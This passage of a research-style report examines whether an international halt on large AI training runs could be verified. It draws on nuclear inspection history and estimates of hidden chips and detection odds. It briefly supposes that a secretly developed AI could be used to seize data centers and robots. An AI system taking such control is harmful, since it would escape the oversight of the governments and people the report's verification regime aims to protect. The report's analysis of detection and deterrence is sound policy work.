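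The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most detailed rules for these visits. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. An operator could erase a cluster's records in much less time. Removing the hardware is harder. A cluster of 16,000 H100s fills 2,000 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, or 260 tonnes in all, and inspectors watching the exits would see the trucks. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep United Nations inspectors away from a convoy near Fallujah. The inspectors still photographed the trucks, which were carrying uranium enrichment equipment.

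No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention. Governments have preferred to raise their doubts privately, partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might provoke a request in return. A halt could avoid this by allowing each side a set number of visits a year without having to justify them. Treaties between the United States and Russia allowed 10 to 28 inspections a year, according to Baker, though only at declared sites. At 28 a year, visiting the roughly 550 American sites that use at least 20 megawatts would take almost 20 years, so the verifier would still need remote evidence to choose among them.

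### Why remote evidence seldom settles the matter

Baker compares this two-stage search to pooled testing for a disease, in which doctors use a cheap test on many people and a more precise one on the few it picks out. Syria's secret reactor at al-Kibar shows why the second stage matters. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not identify it because its builders had disguised the reactor's shape. In 2007, intelligence agencies obtained photographs taken inside, which showed a reactor much like one in North Korea.

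Outsiders can learn something about an underground site by watching the people who go there. Analysts at Stanford University studied a facility that Iran was building inside a mountain near Natanz (Defense One, 2021). Satellite images could not show the inside, so the analysts used software to track the construction workers and could tell when the amount of labor rose or fell. But they knew where to look because Iran had already announced the project.

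Most leads on secret nuclear sites have come from national intelligence agencies. The IAEA has investigated secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Syria. Baker finds that intelligence tips were the main or only reason for the investigation in every case except Iraq, where inspectors had special powers after the Gulf War. The IAEA has no comprehensive process of its own for finding such sites. Its inspectors are valuable mainly because other countries are more likely to believe them than a rival's spies, who can't show how they got their information.

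### What a refused visit implies

A state's refusal to allow an inspection can count as evidence against it. In principle, the IAEA can report a country to the United Nations Security Council because it cannot verify compliance, without proving that the country has diverted nuclear material. Baker summarizes this standard as "guilty until verified innocent". In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council in April. In practice, though, the agency tolerates many smaller refusals and reports only cases with fairly clear signs of a serious violation.

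A state's refusal to allow an inspection is weaker evidence of cheating when innocent states also refuse often. Suppose the verifier starts with a 20% suspicion that the state is cheating, and a guilty state would refuse 80% of the time. If an innocent state would refuse 10% of the time, a refusal raises the suspicion to 67%. If an innocent state would refuse 40% of the time because the building might hold military secrets, a refusal raises it only to 33%.

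Verifiers can make a refused inspection more informative by giving innocent states less reason to refuse. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through soft covers that hid the warheads' design. Inspectors at a suspected data center could similarly count chips without reading any data. The rules also need to cover states that claim they cannot open a site. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, requires such a state to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors at a nearby location or by other means.

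### How long secret programs stayed secret

| Program | Work began | Exposed | Years | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Inspections after Iraq lost the Gulf War |
| Natanz, Iran: planned for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | Intelligence agencies and a dissident group |
| Fordow, Iran: planned for about 3,000 centrifuges | 2006, after some earlier digging | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
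| Al-Kibar, Syria: a reactor producing about 25 MW of heat | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs taken inside |
| Russia's banned missile | Late 2000s | 2013–2014 | About 5 | US intelligence |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |

Iraq's program did the most to change inspections. Part of it operated in buildings next to declared facilities that IAEA inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors' job at the time was to check declared material. The negotiators who gave them that job had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret plants. In response to Iraq's program, the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, which lets inspectors visit and take samples at almost any location in a country, usually with 24 hours' notice. Many countries have declined to sign it.

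The protocol has had few real tests. Baker knows of no country that has tried to build or run a secret nuclear fuel facility while bound by it, though inspectors used it to detect other undeclared activities in Iran. It also doesn't produce quick answers. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries covered by the protocol had undeclared material or activities.

Iran told the IAEA about the Fordow plant in September 2009, reportedly after learning that Western agencies knew of it. The American, French and British leaders announced it days later. A dissident group usually gets the credit for exposing Natanz, but Baker finds it more convincing that American intelligence told the IAEA first. Iran's centrifuge research had begun in 1985, so the program stayed secret for 17 years, although the Natanz site itself was secret for only two.

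Even a two-year delay is four times as long as a six-month training run. However, the delays in the table start with construction or development, and Natanz, Fordow and al-Kibar were all discovered before they had produced anything. A verifier would have a similar chance to find a hidden data center during construction, but would get less warning if the chips went into an existing building.

The true delays are probably longer, because the table leaves out undiscovered programs. Baker thinks there are few of these. He reasons that a state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has a reason to reveal it, and that new governments sometimes disclose what their predecessors did. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. A government with a secretly trained AI model would have less reason to announce it, because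 it could use the model for research or cyberattacks without telling anyone.

### False accusations

In July 1993, the United States accused China of shipping ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran aboard the cargo ship *Yinhe*. The ship waited at sea for weeks before inspectors searched its containers in Saudi Arabia, with American experts present. The inspectors found none of the chemicals. The United States said it had acted in good faith on its intelligence and refused to apologize. Chinese officials would probably remember the case if an American verifier asked to search a Chinese building for chips.

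Five years later, American intelligence suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After long negotiations and a promise of American food aid, a US team visited in May 1999 and found an unfinished complex of empty tunnels. Satellites had shown large-scale digging, but only a visit could show that the tunnels held no reactor.

An inspection resolves a dispute only if the accuser accepts the result. Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the United States said Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, citing in part its purchase of high-strength aluminum tubes that could fit centrifuges. IAEA inspectors concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and reported no sign of a revived program. The United States invaded anyway, and an American survey later found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. A verifier could similarly misread an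 unusual order for chips or cooling equipment.

### How well the nuclear comparison holds

AI inspectors' greatest disadvantage is that training leaves no residue. Enriching uranium scatters tiny particles that stay on walls and floors. In 2003, Iran delayed the IAEA's access to a workshop in Tehran and renovated it, yet samples still contained highly enriched uranium. Inspectors also found processed uranium at al-Kibar in 2008, after Israel had bombed the reactor and Syria had cleared the ruins. At a former data center, inspectors could learn nothing from dust about what the chips had calculated, so they would have to rely on the building, documents and the people who had worked there.

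A finished model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes the Smyth Report, an official history of the American bomb project published five days after the attack on Hiroshima. Soviet engineers used it as a guide, but they still had to build factories to produce the bomb material. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model. When Israel destroyed the reactor at al-Kibar, Syria lost any chance of getting plutonium from it. Destroying a data center after a training run would not destroy copies kept elsewhere, so finding the site late is much less useful.

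In other respects, the AI verifier has an easier job. Few factories make AI chips, whereas Baker describes the sources of uranium and the equipment for processing it as relatively spread out. A 10^26 FLOP training run on H100s also draws 19 megawatts, far more than a centrifuge plant the size of Fordow. But both kinds of verifier have to account for weapons or chips that already exist. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) calls hiding existing weapons the most straightforward way for a state to cheat, since it only has to move them and file a false declaration. The same is true of hiding chips bought before a halt.

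Baker concluded in 2023 that if governments prepared, the main problems of verifying AI agreements could become no harder than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments would need secure ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and a modest inspection system they could expand later. Neither was in place by late 2026. Baker also warned that states might accept less intrusive verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, whose danger had been clearly demonstrated before nuclear verification began.

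In 2025, Baker and others classed inspections for hidden clusters as only a supplement to other methods, because inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites and training spread over many small ones. Detecting a violation also does not guarantee that anyone can stop it. Inspectors caught North Korea understating its plutonium in 1992, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

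### Programs for whistleblowers

Some regulators already pay people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case described by Wasil and colleagues, three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the three whistleblowers received a total of $83 million.

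A state that runs a secret project can watch its employees, block their messages and punish them, so an anonymous hotline may not be enough. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier secure a building near the developer's offices, and that the developer regularly send relevant employees there for private interviews. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a whistleblower would not stand out.

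Interviews could expose a violation even if the employees did not know that anyone had broken the rules. An interviewer could show an engineer the part of the developer's declaration that covers the engineer's own work. If it said that a cluster was answering customers' requests throughout March, but the engineer had been training a model on it that month, the interview would reveal the contradiction. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on what interviewers may ask. Rewards could tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for claims that the verifier can confirm independently. They also mention asylum for whistleblowers.

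Interviews can also expose people who don't intend to reveal anything, if the interviewer asks an unexpected question for which they have no agreed answer. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

The developer could omit from the list anyone who worked at a hidden site. Verifiers could look for the missing people by comparing the list with research papers and social media, and by checking whether the developer has as many engineers as its declared work normally needs. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov used a similar clue in 1942, when he noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

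### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the reports on three AI models. The last two columns show the chance that at least one contributor would report a violation within a year, if each independently had a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so. Both of these individual probabilities are invented.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors | Chance of a report at 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a report at 1 in 10,000 |
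|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 287 | 25% | 3% |
| Llama 3 | 222 | 529 | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini | 712 | 1,254 | 71% | 12% |

Each person's willingness to report matters as much as the number of people, and nobody has measured it for a project like this. The counts also leave out many of the people who build and guard data centers, supply the chips and electricity, or handle the payments, all of whom might notice something. But a secret project could choose loyal people and tell most of them very little. It might also need fewer engineers as AI systems take over more of the programming, although Baker and colleagues expect it to need some people to lead it and maintain the buildings.

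The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, shows that a large secret can be kept from the public and still reach a rival. The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* If just 1 in 10,000 of them had talked each year, that would have been about 13 people a year. Most workers did not know what they were building, and most Americans learned of the bomb only when it was dropped on Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence knew years earlier because scientists such as Klaus Fuchs were passing it information. A leak of that kind would be enough to expose a secret violation of a halt, since the verifier may be a rival government.

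### Spies and closed states

Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other side's consent, by recruiting informants, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. Baker and colleagues would leave this to national agencies, which have decades of experience, instead of giving an international body the power to spy. A smaller country might rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has a strong interest in catching the other breaking the halt.

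AI may make human sources both more valuable and harder to protect. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, concludes that information from people will matter more as AI makes technical surveillance cheap, fills the information environment with false material and perhaps weakens the security of electronic messages. It also warns that security services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their informants.

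Evidence about whistleblowers comes mostly from democracies, where they can turn to courts, journalists and new employers. The Soviet biological weapons program suggests how different a closed state can be. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons in 1972, then expanded its secret program until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not understand the program's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989.

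If the program averaged 30,000 employees over those 16 years, it produced one decisive informant in 480,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 people would have a 0.2% chance of being exposed by an insider each year. This estimate rests on a single case, and the treaty provided no inspections or interviews that might have encouraged others to talk.

Secrets do leak from closed states, however. Foreign agencies learned of Natanz and Fordow within a few years, and in 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. These secrets went to foreign governments that had spent years looking for them, so for a closed state, the strength of a rival's intelligence service may predict exposure better than the number of employees does. This could make a worldwide halt uneven, because the United States would probably need a spy to learn of a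 secret Chinese project, while China might learn of an American one from a newspaper.

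## How large a secret run could be before it is probably found

A verifier has to find a secret run before it ends, or soon enough afterwards to limit the damage. The chance of finding it depends on the size of the site, the length of the run and the number of methods that could expose it. Scher and colleagues consider both size and time in their draft treaty.

### What the draft treaty expects at each size

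The table shows the estimated usefulness of each method to foreign verifiers looking for clusters of a given size. It also shows how soon a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's limit, and when authorities would be expected to have located it.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to reach 10^24 FLOP | 0.1 | 1.2 | 12 | 117 | 731 |
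| Deadline for locating clusters | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Partly useful | – | – |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Supply-chain tracking | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
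| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Partly useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Partly useful | Partly useful | Partly useful | Partly useful | Partly useful |
| Tracking through chip firmware | – | – | – | Partly useful | Partly useful |

These ratings are the judgments of Scher and colleagues, who give no detection rates. "Partly useful" means that a verifier can't rely on the method. The times assume that chips calculate with 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed. The earlier estimates of cluster size assumed 16-bit numbers at 40% of the rated 16-bit speed, which would make each run take about 2.5 times as long. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then need 3 days, one of 1,000 chips 29 days, and one of 100 chips about 290 days.

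The deadlines closely match the times in the row above them. Verifiers would therefore find each class of cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run, with almost no time to spare. If a state kept a 10,000-chip cluster hidden for a month, it could complete 25 runs of 10^24 FLOP, or a single run slightly larger than GPT-4's.

At 100 chips, the methods rated very useful all depend on records, people or access to the building, and none measures anything physical from a distance. Supply-chain tracking keeps its high rating because a chip has a sales record no matter how few chips are used together, but this helps only if the records cover that chip. Inspections keep theirs because anyone inside a data center can tell what it is, though inspectors first need a lead to the site.

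### How separate methods combine

Suppose a verifier uses *n* methods, and each has its own chance *d* of finding a hidden site. If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) … (1 − *dₙ*)

Four methods that each have a 30% chance of finding the site would all miss it 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the verifier would find it 76% of the time. A verifier can therefore detect sites fairly well by combining several mediocre methods.

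In practice, the methods share blind spots. Satellites and power monitoring both tend to miss small sites, for example, and customs and sales records both miss a purchase that left no trail. Suppose that half of all possible hidden sites are out of reach of every method, while each method finds 60% of the rest. Each still has an average success rate of 30%, but the combined chance is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.4^4) = 49%

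With ten independent methods instead of four, the chance of detection would be 97%. If the methods all shared this blind spot, adding more of them could not raise the chance above 50%. A verifier therefore gains most from a method that can find the sites the others miss.

These figures are also only the chances of getting a lead. If inspectors confirmed 80% of correct leads, four independent methods would have a 61% chance of producing proof, compared with a 76% chance of producing a lead.

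### The time a search needs

Verifiers would keep searching throughout a run. If they have a constant rate *r* of discovering it, measured per year, their chance of success within *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

At a discovery rate of 0.5 a year for each hidden site, searchers would catch 22% of six-month runs and 63% of two-year runs. They would also have time to search while workers prepared the site. If preparation took a year and the discovery rate was the same, they would find 53% of six-month runs before training ended.

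| Discovery rate per year | Average time to discovery | Six-month runs caught | Two-year runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6.7 years | 7% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 22% | 63% |
| 1.4 | 9 months | 50% | 94% |
| 4.6 | 2.6 months | 90% | Over 99% |

The top row is close to the record for the six secret weapons programs described earlier, which stayed hidden for almost seven years on average, not counting any programs that were never found. Inspectors under a halt might find secret projects faster, because most of those programs never faced inspectors with broad rights of access. But to catch 90% of six-month runs, they would have to find them about thirty times as fast as those programs were found.

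The discovery rate also depends on the size of the site. Halving the number of chips doubles the length of a run. If it also halves the discovery rate, the overall chance of detection stays the same. Around 10,000 chips, the rate may fall faster than the number of chips, because satellites and power monitoring become less useful. A verifier should therefore expect long runs on a few thousand chips to be especially hard to detect. At 40% utilization, 5,000 H100s would need 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

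### How false alarms use up inspections

The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so verifiers can't visit every building that looks suspicious. Suppose they screen industrial sites in a country as large as the United States, where there is one hidden data center. Their method flags 80% of hidden data centers but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary sites, and the inspectors choose their 20 visits at random from the flagged sites.

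| Sites screened | Ordinary sites wrongly flagged | Chance of visiting the hidden site within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 550 sites using at least 20 MW | 28 | 56% |
| 9,000 sites using at least 2 MW | 450 | 3.5% |
| The same 9,000, counting only sites flagged by two independent methods | 23 | 54% |

The screening method is equally good in the first two rows, but for the smaller sites it is almost useless because nearly all the visits go to false alarms. Requiring two methods to agree solves much of this problem, although the screening then misses the hidden site 36% of the time instead of 20%.

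This conflicts with the earlier way of combining methods, which counted an alarm from any one of them. If verifiers followed up every alarm from four such methods, they would have to investigate about 1,670 ordinary sites. They can use many methods to widen the search or to narrow the list of suspects, but they can't get the full benefit of both.

The treaty's procedure could also limit the number of visits. Its Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, and the council's initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, although doing so would look suspicious. Once the council approves a visit, the country has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from other countries may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. If the accuser asks for an explanation first, the accused country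 has five days to give one, which is longer than a 10,000-chip cluster would need to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP.

### An estimate of how many chips China could hide

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, comes with a more concrete estimate. The group presents its main path, Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under this plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and put them in data centers that both countries could audit.

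Plan A is mostly a slowdown. Companies would keep training models under a shared limit on capability, which the two countries would raise together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts. The plan still depends on neither country having a large secret project.

A supplement to the scenario estimates how many chips China could divert if it began a year before the deal took effect and gave the United States no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China hides the chips competently and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds the chips later. That would be about 0.75% of the roughly 200 million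 H100-equivalents that the world has at the start of 2029 in the scenario.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains why the percentage is so low in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most chips are in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and the rest can be traced through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is closer to a pessimistic case than to a best guess. In a summary of the plan for the Effective Altruism Forum, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that countries could declare. They expect the first monitoring hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new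 data center.

Even a small percentage of the world's chips is a large number. At 40% utilization, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two days, or one of 9 × 10^27 FLOP in half a year. Under a strict limit on training, a verifier could hardly ignore a hidden stock of that size. Running the chips would be harder than storing them, because that many H100s would need about 1.8 gigawatts, as much as 90 sites of 20 megawatts each. Newer chips would need less power for the same computing capacity.

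The estimate also depends on tracking chips much better than governments do today. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China through 2025 made up about 3% of the world's total at the time, more than twice the top of the supplement's range. The same chips would be 0.3% of the 2029 total, but smugglers could bring in many more before then. China could also declare smuggled chips once a deal took effect, so they would not necessarily be hidden from a verifier.

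According to the supplement, a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered by 2040, even without new detection technology, though it states this with less confidence than its other conclusions. It also predicts that better lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data would allow great confidence by then that no such project exists. If "very likely" means a 90% chance over 11 years, the discovery rate would be 0.21 a year. At that rate, the verifier would catch only 10% of six-month runs, even though it would very likely discover a project that lasted all 11 years.

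*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) describes the modelling as the group's current best guess and lists covert projects among the subjects that need more research. Team members had different intuitions about the answer while writing the scenario.

Critics have questioned whether even the median would be safe. One commenter noted that, by some estimates, simulating a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of one H100. If so, 1.5 million H100-equivalents might be enough to develop superintelligence by letting simulated minds learn at high speed. The response from the scenario's side was that a secret project can copy algorithms much more easily than it can get chips, which is why Plan A lets total computing grow while strictly limiting new algorithms. The commenter also asked what would stop a secret project from inventing the forbidden algorithms itself. The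 plan can slow that work by keeping the project short of chips for experiments, but it can't rule it out.

### How the rules for everyone else change the size that matters

A secret project gains less from its chips if everyone else can lawfully use many more. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while permitted AI research uses roughly 100 million, 200 times as many. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that even a country hiding 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox conclude that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

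Under a halt, nobody else may train large models, so a much smaller secret project could take the lead.

| What everyone else may do | Hidden H100-equivalents | How the hidden project compares |
|---|---|---|
| Use about 100 million H100-equivalents for AI research, as in Plan A | 500,000 | It has 0.5% as much computing power |
| Train models up to 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft treaty | 10,000 | In 180 days it could complete a run 60 times the legal limit |
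| Use almost no AI chips, because governments have dismantled them | 100,000 | It might be the largest AI project in the world |

The draft treaty differs from both extremes by letting people keep using existing models on monitored chips. Those chips give a country useful AI services and help with defence, but they don't cancel out the lead a secret run could create. Countries would have to change the rules before using the same chips to catch up.

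Commenters disagree about whether dismantling the chips would make a halt safer. One argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might gain a great deal in a world that had given up its chip industry. Another was less worried, and put the chance that spies would discover such a project above 70%. This commenter thought a secret AI would need factories, robots and more chips before it could threaten anyone, and that other countries would notice these if they were otherwise rare. The commenter also expected most of the project's chips to fail after about five years, and thought the project would struggle to replace them.

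Leaving large amounts of computing power in place creates a separate danger. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* cites Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan accumulates "dry tinder", because companies could quickly turn their chips to forbidden research if the agreement broke down. A country with a more capable secret AI might also use it to take control of some legal data centers and robots. Dismantling most of the chips would remove much of this risk.

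Detection should be easier in a world with few chips, because any large cluster would be illegal and any large order for AI hardware would be suspicious. But verifiers would first have to confirm that countries had destroyed their chips. The 1% accounting error considered earlier would leave 200,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, twice as many as the hidden project in the table's last row has.

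Governments could also take a middle course, restricting the supply of computing power but doing less to suppress new algorithms. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* considers this easier to enforce than the main plan. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one supporter of the idea estimated that it could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. However, better algorithms would make each hidden chip more useful. Another participant expected researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case counting chips in giant data centers would no longer protect anyone.

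### Can anyone verify a worldwide halt?

Skeptics argue that better algorithms could shrink the cluster needed for a dangerous capability from 16,000 H100s to 1,800 in two years, which would make satellites and power monitoring much less useful. They also argue that many of the chips already exist and may be missing from the records. A six-month run, they add, could finish before inspectors had worked through their false alarms, and nobody could be sure of deleting every copy of the finished model. Supporters of verification accept part of this argument. Alexander writes that deals between countries that distrust each other become impossible once dangerous training needs only the kind of hardware that universities own.

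An article in War on the Rocks, an online national security publication, argues that each improvement in verifying AI agreements can make another part of the problem worse. More thorough checks may expose strategically valuable secrets, but protecting those secrets leaves some uncertainty about compliance. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also lets them infer things they were never meant to learn. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more access. If the other country refuses, the agreement may collapse even though no one cheated.

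Supporters reply that verification can work without finding every secret run. It has to make cheating a bad bet for the governments that could attempt it. Suppose a successful secret run would be worth *G* to a government, and being caught would cost it *L*. If the government cares only about the average result, the halt deters it when the chance of detection is greater than

*G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If a government expects to gain as much from a successful secret run as it would lose by being caught, the verifier needs a detection chance above 50% to deter it. That threshold falls to 25% if the loss would be three times the gain, and rises to 90% if the gain would be nine times the loss.

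The draft treaty is meant to deter violations with responses that range from sanctions to sabotage of the project and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. These threats may not stop a government that expects to have a powerful AI before anyone can act. Allowing large amounts of lawful computing would reduce the gain from cheating, because the secret model would face stronger competitors.

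Governments may also be less eager to cheat than the skeptical case assumes. One commenter argued that if the United States and China feared AI enough to accept such strict controls, neither would want to run a secret project. Another replied that each could still gain power over the other by going slightly beyond the agreed limit, however low they set it. Who is right affects how much an empty search should reassure verifiers. Suppose they initially put the chance of a secret project at 5%, instead of the 20% in the earlier example. If a search that would find half of all hidden projects finds nothing, that chance falls to 2.6%.

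Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they warn that advances in AI could make it less effective. Their case is therefore strongest for a halt that starts early, while dangerous training still takes tens of thousands of chips. Skeptics have a much stronger case against a halt that must prevent small runs indefinitely, because nobody has shown that verifiers can find the sites where those runs would take place.

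### Which runs a foreign verifier would probably find

The ratings and the disagreements about them suggest that the chance of finding a six-month run passes 50% somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. This rough judgment assumes that a state builds a single site with H100s during the halt and hides it from a foreign verifier. A longer run would give the verifier more time, while newer chips would make the site smaller and reduce its power use. A regulator with access to domestic records could probably find smaller sites. Confidence would be lower at every size if the state had put old chips in an existing building before the halt.

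| Run (FLOP) | H100s for 180 days | Likely signals | What researchers or authorities have measured | Judged confidence of discovery before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | Chip records, informants | Trusted meters on one campus could detect a 26-kilowatt jump, about a seventh of this load | Very low |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | Chip records, informants, local electricity data | Authorities in Kazakhstan found cryptocurrency farms averaging 240 kilowatts, but nobody knows how many they missed | Low |
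| 10^26 | 16,000 | Those above, plus cooling equipment, a large power connection and payments of about $500 million | At known sites, estimates of power from cooling equipment came within 77% to 118% of reference figures | Moderate, and researchers disagree |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | Those above, plus a substation, a large building project and billions of dollars in purchases | No detection rate for hidden sites; an open catalog covers an estimated 46% of world AI computing, mostly at sites that owners disclosed | High |
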